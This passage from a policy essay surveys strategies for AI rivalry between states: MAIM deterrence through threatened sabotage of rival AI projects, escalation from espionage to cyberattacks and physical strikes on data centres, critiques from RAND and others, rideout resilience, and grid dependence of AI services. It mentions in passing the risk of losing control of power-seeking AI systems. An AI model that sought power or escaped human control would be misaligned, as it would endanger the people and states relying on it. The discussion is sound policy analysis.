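Governments might also try to stop a rival's AI project before it produced anything dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage already exists and can keep the peace. A country that expected a rival to be first to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, would fear domination, or a disaster if the rival lost control. It would therefore sabotage the rival's project, and the rival, knowing this, would hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

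*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage and covert interference with the training of AI models. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then physical attacks on the same sites, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper recommends that states improve their ability to sabotage AI projects by cyberattack so that they can avoid physical attacks, which it describes as probably unnecessary.

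A power plant near a data centre may supply many other customers. Even in Dominion's Virginia service area, most of the electricity goes to customers other than data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres in remote places to keep cities away from any attack. They also want states to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. Neither measure would fully protect people who shared a grid with a site under attack.

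The strategy also conflicts with some ways of making data centres more robust. Hendrycks and colleagues think countries should agree not to fortify large AI data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They fear that even rumours of fortification could make a rival suspect that a country is racing to build superintelligence. They also think burying data centres would be impractical, since construction could take three to five times as long as usual.

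Protection against solar storms should be easier to reconcile with such an agreement. A device that blocks GIC in a transformer would not stop a cyberattack or a missile, so a rival would have little reason to fear it. Metal shielding and weeks of stored fuel could worry a rival more, because they would also help a site survive sabotage.

### Does the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

The strategic argument for MAIM depends largely on how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) supports part of it with game theory. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In the simplest, one-round version, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries choose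 sabotage. The paper then adds repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile because each side can punish the other later. The one-round result shows why sabotage is tempting, but it is little evidence of whether the threat of sabotage would stay stable for years.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says a regime based on threats of sabotage may be the default, and lists destroying data centres among the more extreme steps. For the regime to be stable, each side would need to be able to see what the other was building and disrupt it. The paper expresses hope that countries could improve both abilities if necessary.

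Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, doubts that this would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could strike hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and no clear threshold would show when to attack. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and a misunderstanding could start the conflict the threat was meant to prevent.

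Mazarr's objection that there are too many targets is weaker for cyberattacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues prefer, than for physical attacks, because cyberattacks can reach many sites without aircraft or missiles. Deciding when to attack is a problem for both.

Other critics think deterrence would make AI more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that countries in a long standoff would want AI that strongly favoured their own side against a powerful adversary. Designers would then have a reason to build systems that seek power, which people would be more likely to lose control of. But the paper warns that a race without deterrence would raise the risk of escalation. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the logic of deterrence breaks down. If the first country to build AGI gained an almost permanent advantage, each side would be tempted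 to launch an unfinished, unsafe system to stop the other from winning.

### Riding out an attack

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI infrastructure harder to disable. They model the strategy on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A nuclear force that can ride out an attack, meaning survive it and still respond, gives the enemy less reason to attack and its owner less reason to panic. They want the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and to develop ways of countering rapidly changing, AI-enabled military threats. The strategy's priority is to avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out and to leave leaders with more options, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

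In Mazarr's fuller account of what resilience could involve, the United States and China would each promise not to attack the other's AI projects. They would disperse and conceal parts of their AI infrastructure, protect important sites and add spare capacity. Operators of essential services would prepare to keep them running when some systems fail. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps rather than a sudden leap. If that is right, no single moment would offer an advantage decisive enough to be worth a war.

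The two camps therefore disagree about whether a secure power supply for AI would be good for peace. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a project that nobody can stop dangerous in itself, while RAND's researchers think a project that is easy to stop invites attack. Who is right depends partly on how fast AI could give one country a decisive lead. A sudden leap would strengthen the case for keeping projects vulnerable, because rivals would have no time for other remedies. Slow and uneven progress would strengthen the case for making them resilient.

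Many measures that would make the grid more resilient in a war, such as spare transformers, blocking devices and tested black-start plants, would also help after a solar storm, a cyberattack or an ordinary equipment failure. The growth of AI could help to pay for them. Krejsa notes in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, that demand from data centres is bringing the American grid more investment than any other critical infrastructure sector receives.

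### Services that stop with the grid

The more that hospitals, banks and governments rely on AI services, the more harm a power failure at a data centre can do, including to people whose own electricity still works. This is true even if AI never becomes superintelligent.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) defines risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. The chance of a severe solar storm stays the same as people use more AI. But if the harm from losing AI services doubles while grids and data centres stay equally vulnerable, the risk from losing them doubles too. The report describes AI spreading into biological research, cyber operations and military decisions, where an interruption at the wrong moment could be serious.

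The American Security Project warns that a failure at AI data centres could cascade into other critical infrastructure. It recommends a federal authority to coordinate the sectors on which data centres depend, including water and power. Grid operators decide which areas to reconnect first, but only AI companies and their customers know which services are essential. A list of these services, agreed in advance, could help operators restore power to the right sites.

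The closest evidence about this kind of dependence comes from outages with other causes, such as the software fault at Amazon's Virginia data centres in October 2025. A solar storm would be worse in one respect, because engineers trying to move services elsewhere might have no power or telephones.

Existing cost estimates cover little of this. C-SWIM omits backup generators, so it overestimates the harm to data centres. It also gives a large campus little weight, so it underestimates the losses if backup power runs out.

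Electric grids and AI can also come to depend on each other. Denkenberger and colleagues note that grids rely increasingly on the Internet and other networks for communication and monitoring. If grid operators also came to rely on AI in distant data centres, they might need those data centres to restart the grid that powered them. Operators can avoid this by keeping black-start procedures that work without outside computing and running essential software on their own machines with their own backup power.

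Companies that use AI can take similar precautions. Some could keep a smaller model on local computers, and others could keep staff who know how to do the work by hand, though that knowledge fades without practice. A hospital that worked without its AI tools for one day a year would learn which ones are essential.
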